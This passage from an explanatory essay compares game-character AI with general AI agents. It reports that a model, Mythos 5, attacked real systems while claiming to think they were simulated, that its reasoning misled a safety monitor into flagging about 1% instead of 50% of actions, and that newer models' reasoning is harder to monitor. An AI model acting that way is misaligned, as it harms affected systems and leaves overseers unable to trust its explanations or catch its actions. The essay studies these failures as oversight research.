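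Fear of side effects can also lead a developer to leave out a useful fix. Anthropic's training for Mythos 5 included a few early exercises in which the task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned reward only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version with the exercises and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

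The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. It no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness, and it believes their absence probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it more exercises of this general kind. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

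A responsibility score of 31 prevents theft in every copy of *Oblivion*, but the same repair can even have different results in different AI models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on documents they had learned from earlier.

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' successes are compatible with this, since they had to try many sets of examples before finding one that generalized well.

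Developers can at least check each repair against unrelated tests, as Chen and colleagues did. Predicting side effects beforehand would be better. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works on large models, developers would have something closer to the formula that lets a game programmer see what a change in caution will do.

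### Characters that only have to look right

Ten seconds after the noise, the Investigate condition no longer holds, so the guard stops looking for the thief. The program may then play a recording of him muttering that it must have been the wind. Players like such lines because they make him seem to have thought about it. The puzzled icon in *Creatures* served the same purpose. The line only has to satisfy players, and a programmer who wants the real reason he stopped can read the behavior tree.

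General agents also explain themselves, often in written reasoning before each action. This text can be informative, but developers have no behavior tree to check it against. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, the company had decided that Claude's statements did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

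Its researchers went back to points in the Mythos 5 transcript, changed the evidence and let the model continue. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took much the same actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places, it had responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. When the researchers showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

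The same kind of experiment gave a different result for Opus 4.7. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its assumption that the target was part of the exercise seems to have influenced its behavior. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation looks more like the guard's remark about the wind, which accompanies the behavior without causing it.

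A convincing explanation can mislead software as well as people. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When the monitor could see only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But always removing the reasoning would cause other failures, because the monitor needed it to detect harm by the internal research model that wasn't obvious from the actions alone.

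Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

These methods cannot yet replace reading a behavior tree. In the Mythos 5 investigation, they gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Changing the evidence and observing what the model did gave clearer results, but someone must first doubt the model's explanation to think of running that experiment.
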